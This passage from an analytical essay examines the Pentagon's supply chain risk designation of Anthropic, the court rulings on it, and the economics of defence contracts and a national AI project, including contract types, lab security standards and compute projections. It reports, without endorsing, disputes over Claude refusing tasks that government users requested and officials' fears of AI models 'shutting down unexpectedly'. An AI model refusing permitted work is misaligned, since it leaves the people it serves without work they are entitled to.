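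Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the facts the majority relied on. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Lin had given such incidents less weight. In the refusals she discussed, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

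The difference between the statutes explains only part of the split between the courts. Both also considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, a question that depends much less on the wording of the procurement laws. Lin thought the public statements by Trump and Hegseth showed that the government had retaliated. The majority in Washington thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, and it deferred more to the government on national security than Lin did.

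Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law, arguing that Congress had aimed it at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable is definitely a manipulator, not just a risk.

### The strength of each side's case

The department's best argument is that a commander could discover in the middle of an operation that a model refuses a task, even if Anthropic has no malicious intent. A company's training can leave a model with a tendency to refuse some tasks, and testing may not reveal every case. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), who also supported the department in court, makes a related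 argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

That seems a good reason to buy a different model. It is a weaker reason for a supply chain risk designation, because every lab's models sometimes refuse tasks, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department argued that choosing its own suppliers would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to it. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors too, and noted that Michael never raised the issue in his memo.

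Anthropic's case is strongest on how the department responded to the disagreement. The company had stated its limits openly and offered to leave, so the department could have ended the relationship without calling it a danger to national security. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the designation, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. Anthropic has less to say about why its own judgement should limit what an elected government may lawfully do with a tool it has bought. It answers that a seller can always decline to sell on certain terms, which holds as long as the military can use another supplier.

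On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal her August decision as well. The two sides had announced no settlement.

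Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies, and to defence contractors for unrelated work.

### Replacing Claude on classified systems

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. The work on Palantir's Maven, a system the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved months earlier. The 180-day deadline had passed at the start of September, so the department was slightly late. If it finished on schedule, it replaced its main classified model in about seven months. Getting ChatGPT from a signed contract onto GenAI.mil had taken twice as long. The two jobs were different, but the comparison suggests that the department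 can bring in new models much faster when its leaders insist.

The department does not appear to have published the cost of the migration. Other organizations also bore costs. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some members had to re-engineer products containing Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Time spent replacing a model adds nothing to what users can do until the replacement is at least as good as the original.

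Michael says Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and find Grok much faster than both. But he wrote the memo against Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral, and users may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that the department had stopped updating. Without figures on use or results before and after the change, it is hard to know whether adoption slowed, sped up or paused for a few months.

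He was more persuasive in arguing that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute, because any lab can fall behind the frontier and leave soldiers with an inferior tool. Having several approved suppliers should speed up adoption over time, since the department can switch to whichever model is best for a task, but it also has to test and secure several models instead of one. The department had signed agreements with four labs in 2025 and would probably have added others to its classified networks eventually, so the dispute may have sped up a change that was already coming.

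Meanwhile, parts of the government kept pursuing Anthropic's newest technology. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began deploying it around that time. If the reports are right, one part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model within weeks of the designation. Officials most likely thought Mythos offered something they couldn't get elsewhere.

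### Anthropic's progress while excluded

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, eight months after the designation. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equalled roughly four months of progress at that rate. About a week later, it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which put Anthropic, which had lost its place on the classified networks, about level with OpenAI, which had gained one.

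This shows that a lab can reach the frontier without the Department of Defense as a customer, but not whether Anthropic would have moved faster with the department's business. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. In court it made a somewhat different claim, that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Even $2 billion would be about a tenth of its projected March revenue run rate of $19 billion a year, and would buy a lot of computing power. On the other hand, engineers who no longer had to support classified systems could work on other projects.

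Anthropic also never faced the full force of the penalties. Hegseth's ban on its commercial dealings with defence contractors was in effect for about four weeks before Lin suspended it. The government argued in court that the company had suffered little harm, since its valuation had risen during the dispute and it still had its federal contracts. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic, so their status is unclear.) Lin answered that business had continued as before because of the injunction. The same point applies to the evidence on frontier pace. Fable 5.2 shows how a lab fares when it loses defence work but a court blocks the other penalties, and is weak evidence of how it would fare if its other large customers had to leave too.

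Labs also plan their computing and research well ahead, so money lost in 2026 might slow model development only in 2027. Anthropic was unusually strong at the time of the dispute, with private revenue growing very fast. A smaller lab that depended on government orders might have had to cut its next training run.

### Leverage over the labs

The department's power over Anthropic came mostly from its influence on other customers, rather than from what it was paying. It had publicly obligated about $2 million under the 2025 agreement, while the penalties threatened a thousand times that much revenue. Over a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis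 for the ban on commercial dealings, but companies had started reviewing their ties to Anthropic well before a court could rule on the ban.

Anthropic still did not give in, and the department never got Claude on the terms it wanted. The department also never used the Defense Production Act, the only tool that might have forced the company to supply the model. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from obtaining frontier AI for any lawful use, because by May eight other companies had agreed to provide models or computing on roughly those terms. Each side could walk away because several labs had models of similar quality. If one lab were a year ahead of the rest, the department would lose much more by excluding it and would have more reason to try to compel it.

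The D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, makes it riskier for a lab to sell to the military and then insist on limits, because the lab could receive a designation that costs it far more than the contract is worth. Some labs will probably respond by accepting any lawful use the department wants, which would speed up adoption and give the government more say over the direction of AI development. Others might keep their best models away from defence work from the start. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands. The large labs' willingness to sign in the spring suggests that acceptance will be more common among them, although they signed before the appeals court ruled.

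## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory identifies how a government contract could change the pace of AI progress and the conditions under which each effect matters. Neither theory nor Anthropic's record alone is enough to establish how much a defence contract matters to a frontier lab. A contract could speed a lab up by providing extra money, guaranteed demand, and quicker access to power, land and chips. It could slow the lab down if it diverts researchers, puts them under strict security rules, fixes the wrong specification, takes too long to sign, or leaves the government free to change the terms after the lab has invested.

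### Money, power and chips

Government money speeds up research only if it pays for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. A company that can borrow or sell shares freely will already fund every project whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital. If a government pays it $200 million for a finished product, the company is richer, but a larger training run is no more profitable than before. The company may raise $200 million less from investors instead. Government money can speed up research if investors won't provide the capital, or if it covers part of the cost of each additional experiment, making more experiments worthwhile.

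Investors sometimes hold back because they can't judge unfinished research, because competitors would copy much of the benefit, or because the project is too large. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, which might be possible by 2030. The run would need around 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, making it one of the largest investments any company has ever made. But Belfield also notes that investors see a clear return from frontier AI and were already willing to put in tens of billions. Given how much the largest technology companies now plan to spend, a shortage of capital is probably not what holds back the leading labs. It more plausibly holds back small labs, or research with little commercial use.

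In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has worked inside a frontier lab, takes a similar view. jhallard considers money the fastest tool a government has but rarely the most powerful, because talent, infrastructure and the ability to turn research quickly into the next model are scarcer than cash.

A government can help an AI company build infrastructure sooner, because even a lab with billions of dollars may have to wait for a building permit or a connection to the electricity grid. In the joint public-private project that Belfield proposes, the government would mainly bring the partners together, secure land, permits and energy quickly, and provide strong security. An ordinary software contract includes none of this help, so a company would get it only if the government added it to the deal.

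The government would find it harder to help with chips than with power, because the supply of chips is nearly fixed in the short run. A new power plant adds capacity, but a priority order under the Defense Production Act would move one lab ahead of another in the queue for chips. The order would speed up frontier progress only if the favored lab used the chips better than the other would have, and officials might well choose a lab for its willingness to cooperate instead. jhallard warns that backing a compliant lab that trails the frontier could drive away its competitors and remove the pressure that made them all move quickly.

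### Guaranteed demand and the hold-up problem

A company with plenty of money may still not build a product if it isn't sure anyone will pay for it. General chatbots have many buyers, but a model that works on an isolated military network and translates rare languages may have only one or two, so a firm promise to buy could determine whether a company builds it.

The government has to make its promise before the company invests. Suppose a government values such a system at $120 million. The company would have to spend $60 million to develop it and another $30 million to install it, so the project is worth doing. But once the company has spent the $60 million, it can't get that money back, and the government can bargain as if installation were the only cost. If the two sides split the remaining $90 million of value equally, the company receives $45 million beyond its installation costs and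 loses $15 million overall. A company that foresees this loss won't start the project, which economists call the hold-up problem. If the government commits in advance to pay $100 million for a working system, the company earns $10 million and the government gains $20 million.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) was the first formal analysis of these commitments. It models the problem as a donor bargaining, on behalf of a poor country, with a vaccine maker that has already sunk its investment. The remedy is a fund that pays a set subsidy for each unit the country buys until the money runs out, as in a $1.5 billion pilot for pneumococcal vaccine. In the model, the best design depends heavily on how far the product is from completion. A scheme that worked for a nearly finished vaccine could therefore be a poor model for early AI research,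 where the buyer can't yet describe the product. Belfield suggests that, because companies have already ordered the current generation of AI chips, a public project could make an advance commitment to buy the next.

Hold-up matters most when what a company builds is worth little to anyone else. A lab can sell a general model to millions of other customers, but it can't easily resell an accredited installation on a classified network. The Department of Defense demanded looser terms when Claude was already on such a network, which fits this pattern, although that dispute was about permitted uses rather than price. Labs that expect such demands will probably invest less in versions for government, which would slow adoption more than it would slow frontier research.

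The damage could spread further if investors came to think that a government might take over whatever a lab builds. jhallard describes a scenario in which that fear lowers a lab's valuation, making it harder for the lab to raise money and pay for computing it has already ordered. Anthropic's valuation rose during its dispute, which counts against this scenario as a prediction, though a court had suspended the worst of the penalties. The government can also become dependent on a lab. Once an army has built its procedures around one model, the supplier has more bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

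### Moving researchers to government work

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and its frontier research output is proportional to the number working on it. If the lab moves 50 of them to a government contract, the remaining 950 produce 95% as much as before. To make up the loss, the contract must make each remaining researcher 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053 times as productive, a gain of about 5.3%. More computing power or unusually good data might achieve that, but a contract worth a few million dollars seems unlikely to produce so large a gain.

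The result depends on who moves. If the 50 people produced 10% of the lab's output, the rest would have to become 11.1% more productive to replace it. This could well happen. jhallard thinks that a handful of researchers can separate a leading lab from an average one, and that someone at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as someone at the 75th. But large teams usually get less from each extra person. If output rises with the square root of staff, losing 50 people reduces the lab's output by only 2.5%, and a 2.6% gain in productivity makes up for it.

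The lab could also hire replacements. If they are as good as the people who moved, the lab loses only the time it takes to train them. But if all the frontier labs recruit from the same small pool, each replacement comes from another lab, so the world's best models don't improve any faster. Public money may then raise researchers' pay more than it increases the amount of research they do.

Staff may become less of a constraint as AI does more of the work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that once a lab comes close to automating its research, its models will be worth more for that research than for serving customers. A government contract would then slow the lab's research mainly by using computing power, because a chip that is answering an analyst's questions can't also run one of the lab's automated researchers.

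### Specifications and delay

Officials writing a contract have to describe what they want, which is easy when they are buying 50,000 licences to a finished chatbot but hard when they are buying research. jhallard recalls experiments at a frontier lab that worked brilliantly for reasons nobody could explain, and disappointing training runs that took careful analysis to understand. If a contract fixes a technical design for two years, the lab may have to deliver something it already knows is outdated, or spend months renegotiating.

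A contract that specifies results and leaves the method open avoids this problem but creates another. Officials can check a benchmark score or a compliance form much more easily than they can see how quickly a lab is learning, so a lab that depends on government orders has a reason to work on what they can check. This matters more when the government provides a larger share of the lab's revenue. Commercial customers mostly pay for useful models, so as long as they provide nearly all the revenue, a badly chosen government target shouldn't distort research much.

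The faster a product changes, the more a procurement delay hurts the buyer. A bridge delivered a year late is still much the same bridge, but in jhallard's scenario a model obtained by the government falls behind the best commercial models within three months. Delay mostly affects adoption. It slows frontier research only if a lab keeps people or computing idle until the contract is signed, or postpones work that it can't afford to start alone.

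Some delay comes from safeguards on public money. *Subpart 16.3* of the US procurement rules requires an agency that wants a cost-plus contract to prepare a written plan and have it signed by an official at least one level above the contracting officer. The company also needs an accounting system that can track the contract's costs, and the agency needs enough staff to supervise the work.

### Paying for overruns

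Economists use a simple formula to show how a contract divides the risk of overruns:

profit = agreed fee + b × (target cost − actual cost)

The number b is the company's share of any saving or overrun. The contract is cost-plus when b = 0 and fixed-price when b = 1. The table compares a $20 million overrun with a $20 million saving on a project with a target cost of $100 million and a fee of $8 million.

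| Company's share, b | Profit if the work costs $120 million | Government pays | Profit if the work costs $80 million | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | $8 million | $128 million | $8 million | $88 million |
| 0.5 | −$2 million | $118 million | $18 million | $98 million |
| 1 (fixed-price) | −$12 million | $108 million | $28 million | $108 million |

Cost-plus contracts suit uncertain research because the company doesn't bear the risk of a cost that nobody can estimate. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million. A fixed price of $108 million would bring the company either a $58 million profit or a $42 million loss. A small lab might not survive the loss, so it would refuse the work, demand a much higher price or choose the safest technical approach. Under a cost-plus contract with an $8 million fee, it earns the same profit either way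 and can try an approach that may fail. The government can also change the goal as it learns more, without renegotiating a fixed price.

The weakness of a cost-plus contract is that the company keeps none of what it saves. Suppose it could cut the project's cost by $10 million by assigning better engineers, but losing them would cost the rest of the business $4 million. If the company keeps a share b of the savings, it gains from moving the engineers only if b is above 0.4. Under cost-plus, b is zero, so the company would leave them where they are. This may be the most realistic problem with cost-plus for a frontier lab, because the government repays salaries but not the progress the lab gives up elsewhere, which gives the lab a reason to put weaker staff on the contract.

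The formula also has no term for time. Slow work usually costs more because the company has to keep paying salaries, so a higher b puts some indirect pressure on it to finish sooner. A government that cares mainly about speed would do better to pay extra for early delivery.

Even a fixed price rewards efficiency only temporarily. IDA (2013), a paper from a defence research institute, describes a cycle in which a contractor cuts its costs and keeps the savings until the government notices and offers less for the next contract. If the government adjusted its prices immediately, the contractor would have little reason to cut costs.

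US rules reflect much of this reasoning. *Subpart 16.3* allows cost-plus contracts only when an agency can't define its needs or estimate the costs well enough for a fixed price. It bars them for commercial products, so an agency can't buy a standard chatbot this way. In April 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to make fixed-price contracts the default, arguing that cost reimbursement gives companies little incentive to control spending. The order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the head of the Department of Defense to approve other types of contract above $100 million. Research and development is exempt from that step, though officials must still justify each exception in writing. This division seems sensible, provided officials recognise when a project is really research.

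### Security against state-level spies

The security rules attached to government work could slow a lab more than any of the payment terms. RAND, a research organisation, grades AI security on a scale from SL1 to SL5. The top level, SL5, should stop most high-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

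The draft standard for SL5 would change researchers' daily work. The lab's development network would have no connection to the outside world. Only code that the lab had tested and signed in advance could run near the weights of its best models. Only staff with the highest internal clearance could enter secure areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. Each store of weights would stay in a single building, and large transfers would travel on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft's speculative workaround is for the sites to exchange their training updates once a day by physical delivery.

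*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the effect on researchers. They would wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. They would also have limited access to the newest models, which would hinder them more as those models get better at research. Safety research might suffer most, since much of it involves testing the most capable model available. Belfield adds that government facilities often ban personal devices and ordinary office software, and that vetting can cover employees' finances, drug use and sexual preferences. Researchers who can get a job at any lab may prefer one without these restrictions and this vetting.

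Nobody in this debate gives a measured figure for how much strict security slows a lab. Suppose it slows an American lab by 10%, so that the lab loses 1.2 months of progress a year. American labs led Chinese ones by about seven months in early 2026, according to jhallard. If a successful theft would wipe out that whole lead, strict security saves more of the lead than it loses, on average, when it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 17 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7).

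Protecting AI models from theft is easier to justify as a way to stay ahead of a rival state than as a way to speed up frontier progress. A theft gives the rival a better model without making the original worse, and could speed up global progress for a while by giving the rival's researchers a better starting point. Security would speed up frontier progress mainly by protecting the reward for being first. Without that reward, investors might put less into the next model.

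Government help could make the rules cheaper to follow. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that labs underinvest in top-level security because they would pay for it while the whole country benefited. Co-funding, shared facilities or a guaranteed purchase could correct this. Labs also need things they can't buy, such as counterintelligence support and the legal authority to vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency does. For instance, an American company can't lawfully reject job applicants for being non-citizens unless the government requires it to. Thiergart and colleagues name classified contracts as one possible way to get adequate vetting.

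Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab would need at least five years and active government support to reach SL5. Some of them work for Irregular, a security firm that could profit if labs took their advice, but they accept that overly strict vetting can slow research and put off talented people. The think tank IFP proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. It says that developing them would not in itself slow AI down, which is mostly right, although the work would take up engineers who could be doing something else.

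A lab that had to meet SL5 under its own contract would be at a disadvantage to its competitors, which would not happen under a rule that bound every lab. The effect also depends on which work the security rules cover. The classified agreements of 2026 put models on government networks, so a lab can keep a small cleared team for that work without restricting its other researchers. If a future contract covered model training, the restrictions would reach the people on whom frontier progress depends.

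### The scarce input

Whether a government contract speeds up a lab depends on which input the lab is short of. Suppose a lab has enough computing for 100 experiments a month but only enough staff to run 80. A contract gives it 10% more computing and takes away 5% of its staff. The lab now runs 76 experiments, a fall of 5%, and the extra computing goes unused. A second lab has enough staff for 100 experiments but only enough computing for 80. The same contract lets it run 88, a rise of 10%, because it had more staff than it needed.

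Real labs can partly substitute one input for another, so the effects would be less stark, but a contract could still either speed up or slow down progress. Theory can't determine the direction without evidence on which inputs are scarce, how quickly their supply responds to higher spending, and whether the government adds to that supply or just takes a share of it. The effect could also change during a single contract. If AI takes over more of the research, a lab that was short of researchers could become short of chips and electricity, and a contract that slowed it down in the first year might speed it up in the third.

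## Projections and expert arguments about a national AI project

If labs mainly lack computing power, a government could help them more by combining their existing chips than by buying a product from any one of them. This would require a national project in which the government pools private companies' chips, money and staff. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a programme its top recommendation. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The United States has not tried this, so the debate rests on projections and expert judgement.

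### Epoch AI's projection

The most detailed projection comes from Epoch AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 500 times the computation used to train Grok 3, the largest model known at the time. They looked mainly at hardware limits and assumed ample money and political support.

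Berg and Ho based the budget on past government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and NASA cost about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme. NASA's share would be $244 billion a year in today's economy, and Berg and Ho converted that into training compute as follows.

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, with a dollar buying 30% more computing each year | As much hardware as $779 billion would buy at 2025 prices |
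| Multiply by what Nvidia's H100 chip delivers per dollar, 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second | 1.7 × 10²² operations per second |
| Run all the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Assume they reach 40% of their top speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Double the result, because the chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Berg and Ho then checked this by counting chips instead of dollars. They extrapolated Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI computing, and arrived at a stock equal to 27 million H100s. They say this stock could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which looks a little high. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so with the assumptions in the table, 27 million of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to the headline estimate.

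The claim that a project would run about two years ahead of schedule depends on the trend used for comparison. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 3 in early 2025, that trend reaches 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 and 3 × 10²⁹ near the end of that year. A run of either size completed by the end of 2027 would therefore be 15 to 23 months early.

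Readers can check these calculations, but Berg and Ho's conclusion that a national project could substantially accelerate AI progress goes beyond them, because training compute is only one input to the pace of frontier AI. A lab that waited until 2029 to train on this scale would also have had two more years to improve its methods.

### The gain from pooling chips

Part of the gain requires no extra money or electricity. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it has now. Compute is growing fourfold a year, so a fourfold increase equals one year of growth and a fivefold increase about 14 months. The project would get this gain only once, and would then have to buy new chips like everyone else.

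A two-year lead requires 16 times as much compute as the trend (4 × 4), so pooling leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Higher spending can't account for much of it, because the $244 billion budget is about what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend anyway. Most of the rest probably comes from their assumption that the whole stock of chips would train a single model for 100 days. Labs normally use many of their chips to serve customers and try out ideas, so a project that stopped doing both for three months would lose revenue and experiments in exchange for one very large model.

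Berg and Ho acknowledge that before a big training run, a lab does smaller ones to find problems, and that these take time however many chips the lab owns. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A 500-fold increase in under three years would leave little time for these smaller runs. They also point out that a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, might prompt a government to start a national project just as its chip supply was failing. The estimate also doesn't account for a huge new buyer driving up the price of chips.

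### The projection compared with 2026

The four private companies with the largest capital budgets plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, three times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. Not all of that money goes into AI training, but it is now hard to argue that a national project would speed up AI because only a state could afford it. Any remaining gain would have to come from pooling resources and from easier access to power and permits.

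More recent data from Epoch AI allow a rough check on pooling. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had over a million. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies around 20 million worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024.

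| Chips in the pool | H100 equivalents | Compared with OpenAI alone | Head start at fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's | 2.7 million | 1.6 times | 4 months |
| Those of five labs the size of OpenAI | 8.5 million | 5 times | 14 months |
| Everything the five largest owners hold | 14 million | 8 times | 18 months |

The one-year figure therefore still looks reasonable for a project that absorbed all the leading labs, though merging only two would gain much less. To gain 18 months, the government would have to take computing away from the banks, retailers and other businesses that rent it. The head start would also be shorter if Google's AI lab already has more computing than OpenAI, which is possible. About 4 million of Google's 5 million H100 equivalents come from its own TPU chips, which need different software from Nvidia's chips, so training one model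 on both would be difficult.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. A lab that kept up that growth could reach the size of the pool on its own only about a year later.

Power looks like a tighter constraint than it did in 2025. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They thought the country could supply this because developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a January 2026 estimate of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100 equivalents. At that rate, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts. More efficient chips will lower that figure, but 7.4 is probably too low, because the 2025 calculation assumed 40%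 utilisation and chips can draw most of their full power while achieving 40% of their theoretical speed.

Berg and Ho also expected the Defense Production Act to help, partly by letting the government requisition power from existing plants, but the Act no longer allows that. The government could still use it to move a project's orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue, which would help if equipment was causing the delay.

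Local opposition might be harder to overcome. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that TIME magazine cited polling in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. The government could help a federal project with land and permits, but it could do the same for private labs without merging them. Pooling is the only part of the projected gain that requires a national project, and an ordinary contract with one company can't provide it.

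The nearest existing programme is the Genesis Mission, to which federal agencies have committed over $5 billion across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total is about 3% of one year of Apollo-scale spending, and the programme aims to apply AI to science rather than to train the largest possible model.

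### Aschenbrenner's predicted government project

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a national project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge within a few years, the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies would form around the project. He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

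He reasoned that after a few more jumps in capability, officials in Washington would see the stakes and refuse to leave the country's most important defence project to startups. He also thought private labs had no hope of stopping an all-out espionage campaign on their own. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar security case, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Both arguments could hold even if a government project were no faster than a private one, as long as it were better protected.

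So far, Aschenbrenner has been much better at predicting technology than politics. Dubach reviewed his forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026 and judged that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. But there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened export controls. Dubach calls this verdict provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Still, AI has improved about as quickly as Aschenbrenner expected without leading Washington to take over, which counts against his prediction that the one would lead to the other.

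Events since then suggest that the government will back several private companies at once. Stan reports that President Trump, in an interview published in October 2026, said he would not nationalise the frontier labs but "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The following month, the administration was planning to name more than two dozen AI "national champions" and help them sell abroad (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). Neither policy would pool the companies' chips.

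Public ownership of AI companies wouldn't necessarily stop them from competing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would use a one-time tax to move half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund with seats on their boards. The fund might have enough influence to push the companies to cooperate, but the bill's declared purpose is to share AI's profits and give the public a vote, and the companies could keep competing as before.

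Forecasts of a full national project are scarce. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a play-money prediction market, at one point put the chance at 35%. Its demanding conditions include moving a core team of at least 200 researchers to a secure location. Some people in the industry take the possibility seriously. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in June 2026 that he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalise them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mused in March that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Both men have business with the government, and their remarks were not careful forecasts.

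A financial crash could also lead to nationalization. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, because they want public AI models that serve democratic values rather than corporate profits. Their argument is about the direction of AI development, but a takeover after a crash could also greatly affect the pace of frontier research, because public money helps research most when private investors have stopped funding it. Such a crash is conceivable, since Lichtenberg cites OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, although Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter.

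### Cowen's case for private labs

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (The Free Press, 15 March 2026) that a national project would slow AI down. According to a summary in TBPN Digest, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he observes that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more powerful. He also argues that governments won't pay top AI researchers the tens of millions of dollars they earn, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He concludes that bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies that drive progress and let competitors take the lead.

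The observation about China is the most useful, because a strong state there had the opportunity to build the best models itself. It isn't conclusive, since China has also had fewer good chips. The point about salaries depends on how the government sets up the project. A civil service laboratory would struggle to hire the best people, whereas a project that paid private labs to do the work could leave their salaries unchanged.

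Cowen does want the government to buy AI. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he recommends combining fast private development with a "prudent technocratic approach to military procurement". He adds that the biggest danger is a government with the most powerful AI becoming "the bad guy itself". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly wrote in June that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government and could end in Chinese-style social control. Even if these worries are justified, a national project could still be faster.

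In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, predicts that nationalization would replace open experimentation with extensive reviews. He notes that hardly anyone had heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. The next such firm might never get started if the government had already committed the country's chips to one project.

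### One project or several

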